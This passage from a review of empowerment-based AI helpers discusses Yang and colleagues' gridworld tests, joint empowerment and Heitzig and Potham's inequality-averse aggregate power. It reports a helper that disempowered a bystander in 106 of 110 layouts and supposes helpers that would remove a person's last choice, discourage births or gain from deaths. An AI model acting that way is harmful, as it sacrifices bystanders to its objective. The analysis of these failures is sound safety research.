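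The shares in the table also depend on how the program generated the layouts. It started the recipient where it could easily be trapped and put boxes next to it. It placed the other boxes away from the bystander's shortest route and rejected any layout that cut the bystander off from its goal. The recipient therefore had a lot to gain and the bystander had a lot to lose. This is a reasonable way to look for a failure, but it can't show how common one would be in a home or an office.

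The grids were also only five by five cells, so one misplaced box can close off much of the space. To estimate a person's empowerment, the program tried each possible first action, let everyone move at random for the remaining steps, and recorded where the person ended up. This measures control under random behaviour, but the simulated people headed for their goals. They planned their routes by a fixed rule and did not learn from the helper's behaviour. A real bystander might learn to keep out of the helper's reach, push the box back or complain.

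### Rewarding the sum of both empowerments

A simple remedy is to reward the helper for the sum of the recipient's and the bystander's effective empowerment. Yang and colleagues call this "joint empowerment" and credit the idea to van der Heiden and colleagues, who use the term for a different measure that treats everyone's combined actions as the input to one channel.

Suppose two people each have a switch that toggles the same light, and each presses their switch at random half the time. Knowing what one of them did doesn't help you predict whether the light is on, so the sum of their effective empowerments is zero. Acting together, they can set the light as they like, so the capacity of the combined channel is 1 bit. The combined measure treats the two people as one organism and doesn't show how they share control.

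To test the sum, Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of the first hand-built grid by moving the goals and a key that an agent had to collect first. The walls, boxes and starting positions stayed the same. A helper that maximised only the recipient's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 versions. In the other four, a goal in the hallway kept the helper from pushing the box into place.

The researchers then trained helpers on the sum in those 106 layouts. Choosing layouts where the first helper had done harm could make the remedy look more effective than it is, but they left out only four, so this matters little. A bigger limitation is that all 106 are variations on one floor plan.

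The main text of the 2025 paper reports that the new helper increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The appendix instead reports an increase in 51 layouts (48%) and continued disempowerment in 55 (52%), so the main text seems to have swapped the percentages. The appendix also classes a layout as disempowering only if the recipient gained empowerment while the bystander lost it, so a layout where both lost empowerment would not count.

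In the group with an increase, the bystander's empowerment was 2.08% higher than with a random helper. In the other group it was 0.59% lower, which could be chance. These differences are small, but the bystander did clearly better than with a helper that ignored it. The bystander's reward also rose, while the recipient's fell.

Whether that is a good result depends on the helper's purpose. The 2025 paper treats the recipient's loss as a failure of assistance. The revision adds that a helper that accepts this loss may better fit the wider society's values. In the original layout, the recipient still did better with a helper that protected the bystander than with a random helper.

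The sum values each bit of control equally, no matter who has it. Suppose the helper could increase the recipient's options from 4 to 16 by reducing the bystander's from 2 to 1. The recipient would gain 2 bits and the bystander would lose 1, so the sum would rise from 3 bits to 4. A helper rewarded for the sum would therefore make this trade, even though it would leave the bystander with no choice.

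### Giving more weight to people with less power

Heitzig and Potham propose a way of combining people's power that would stop the helper from doing this. They start from individual power, I, their measure based on how many goals a person could attain, and define *aggregate power* as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum is over people and ξ (xi) is above zero. Each person's term is large when they have little power and close to zero when they have a lot. A higher ξ gives more weight to those with the least.

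If every option in the example attains a different goal, the recipient starts with 2 bits of individual power and the bystander with 1. With ξ = 1, the terms add up to ¼ + ½ = 0.75. After the change they add up to 1/16 + 1 = 1.06. A larger sum means less aggregate power, so the helper would leave the bystander's options alone.

The formula follows from conditions like those used for individual power. One is that delaying every goal equally, which subtracts the same number of bits from everyone, must not change how two situations rank. Among objectives that add up a separate term for each person, only three kinds of term meet this condition: I, 2^(ξI), and −2^(−ξI). The first gives the plain sum. Heitzig and Potham also require that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one increase the total, and only the third kind of term does that.

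The formula puts a limit on what can make up for the loss of someone's last choice. Suppose k + 1 people have 1 bit each. Their terms add up to

(k + 1) × 2^(−ξ).

If one person drops to zero bits, that person's term alone is 2⁰ = 1. The others' terms are always above zero, however powerful they become, so the new sum is more than 1. The change must therefore lower aggregate power if the original sum was at most 1, which means

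k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

With ξ = 1, no gain to one other person can make up for the loss, and with ξ = 2, no gain to three others can. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham choose ξ = 1 for this reason and relate it to the idea of minimal individual rights, under which people are entitled to some choices no matter what others would gain by taking those choices away.

Trade-offs become easier to justify as people have more options. The table shows how many options the helper would have to give one person to justify taking one away from another, assuming ξ = 1.

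| Options the person has | Extra options needed if the other person has equally many | Extra options needed if the other person has twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 3 | 4 | No number is enough |
| 4 | 3 | 17 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 | 2 | 5 |

A person's last choice is also much less protected when many other people are involved. Suppose ξ = 1 and a million others have 1 bit each. Taking the person's last choice increases the sum by ½, but the others can offset this by gaining about 1.4 millionths of a bit each, so the protection is hardly a right in the ordinary sense. To rule out this trade, ξ would have to be about 20, but then a small gain for someone with 1 bit would count about a million times as much as an equal gain for someone with 2 bits.

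The rule protects a person from losing their only choice only when the person who would benefit already has a choice. If one person has 1 bit and another has none, a helper with ξ = 1 would take away the first person's only choice in order to give the second person 2 bits, because this lowers the sum it minimizes from 1.5 to 1.25.

Heitzig and Potham expect a helper that is averse to inequality to divide resources equally if people's power rises steadily with their resources, but unequally if power rises steeply enough. Suppose two people share four coins, and a ferry ticket costs four coins and gives its owner 3 bits of power. If each person got two coins, neither could do anything with them, so the helper would buy a ticket for one of them.

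They acknowledge that this much concern for the weakest may look extreme. They have not tested aggregate power with several people, so its advantage over the plain sum is still theoretical.

### Whose power the helper counts

With the plain sum, the designer has to decide which bystanders to include, and the helper has to know what actions each can take. Yang and colleagues doubt this is realistic when there are many bystanders. Anyone the designer left out, such as someone in the next room, would be no better protected than before.

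Aggregate power includes every person in the helper's model and gives the recipient no special status. This suits a public service better than a personal assistant. If the recipient had 3 bits of power and a stranger had half a bit, the helper would usually increase aggregate power more by helping the stranger.

Heitzig and Potham's alternative, which uses long-term power only as a limit on ordinary assistance, would keep the helper working for one person but still allow some harm to bystanders. If the recipient's power rises from 1 bit to 5 while a bystander's falls from 2 bits to 1.2, then with ξ = 1 the sum of their terms falls from 0.75 to 0.47. Aggregate power therefore rises, and the limit permits the action. A separate limit for each bystander would prevent this, but it could also stop the helper from doing anything useful in a crowded place.

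The helper might also give its recipient the means to harm others, such as a key that locks a shared door. Heitzig and Potham expect their helper to be reluctant to do this, because it would put the weakest people at risk. They have not analysed this case formally or studied how people affect one another's power.

Aggregate power also causes a problem when the number of people can change. Each additional person adds a positive term to the sum, so aggregate power falls even if nobody else loses anything. With ξ = 1, four people with 1 bit each have an aggregate power of −1 bit, and eight such people have −2. A helper comparing these situations would prefer the smaller population and have a reason to discourage births. It could also gain from a death if the designer removes dead people from the sum instead of keeping them in it with zero bits. Heitzig and Potham say that problems of population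 ethics, and of who counts as human, are likely to arise in very large settings.

*Be Considerate* (2021) proposes agents that pursue their own task while learning to consider the future welfare and agency of whatever their actions affect, including people and passive processes such as waterways. An adjustable weight determines how much others matter relative to the agent itself, from not at all to completely. This makes the moral choice explicit, but someone still has to set the weight, and the people it affects most may be bystanders who have no say in it.
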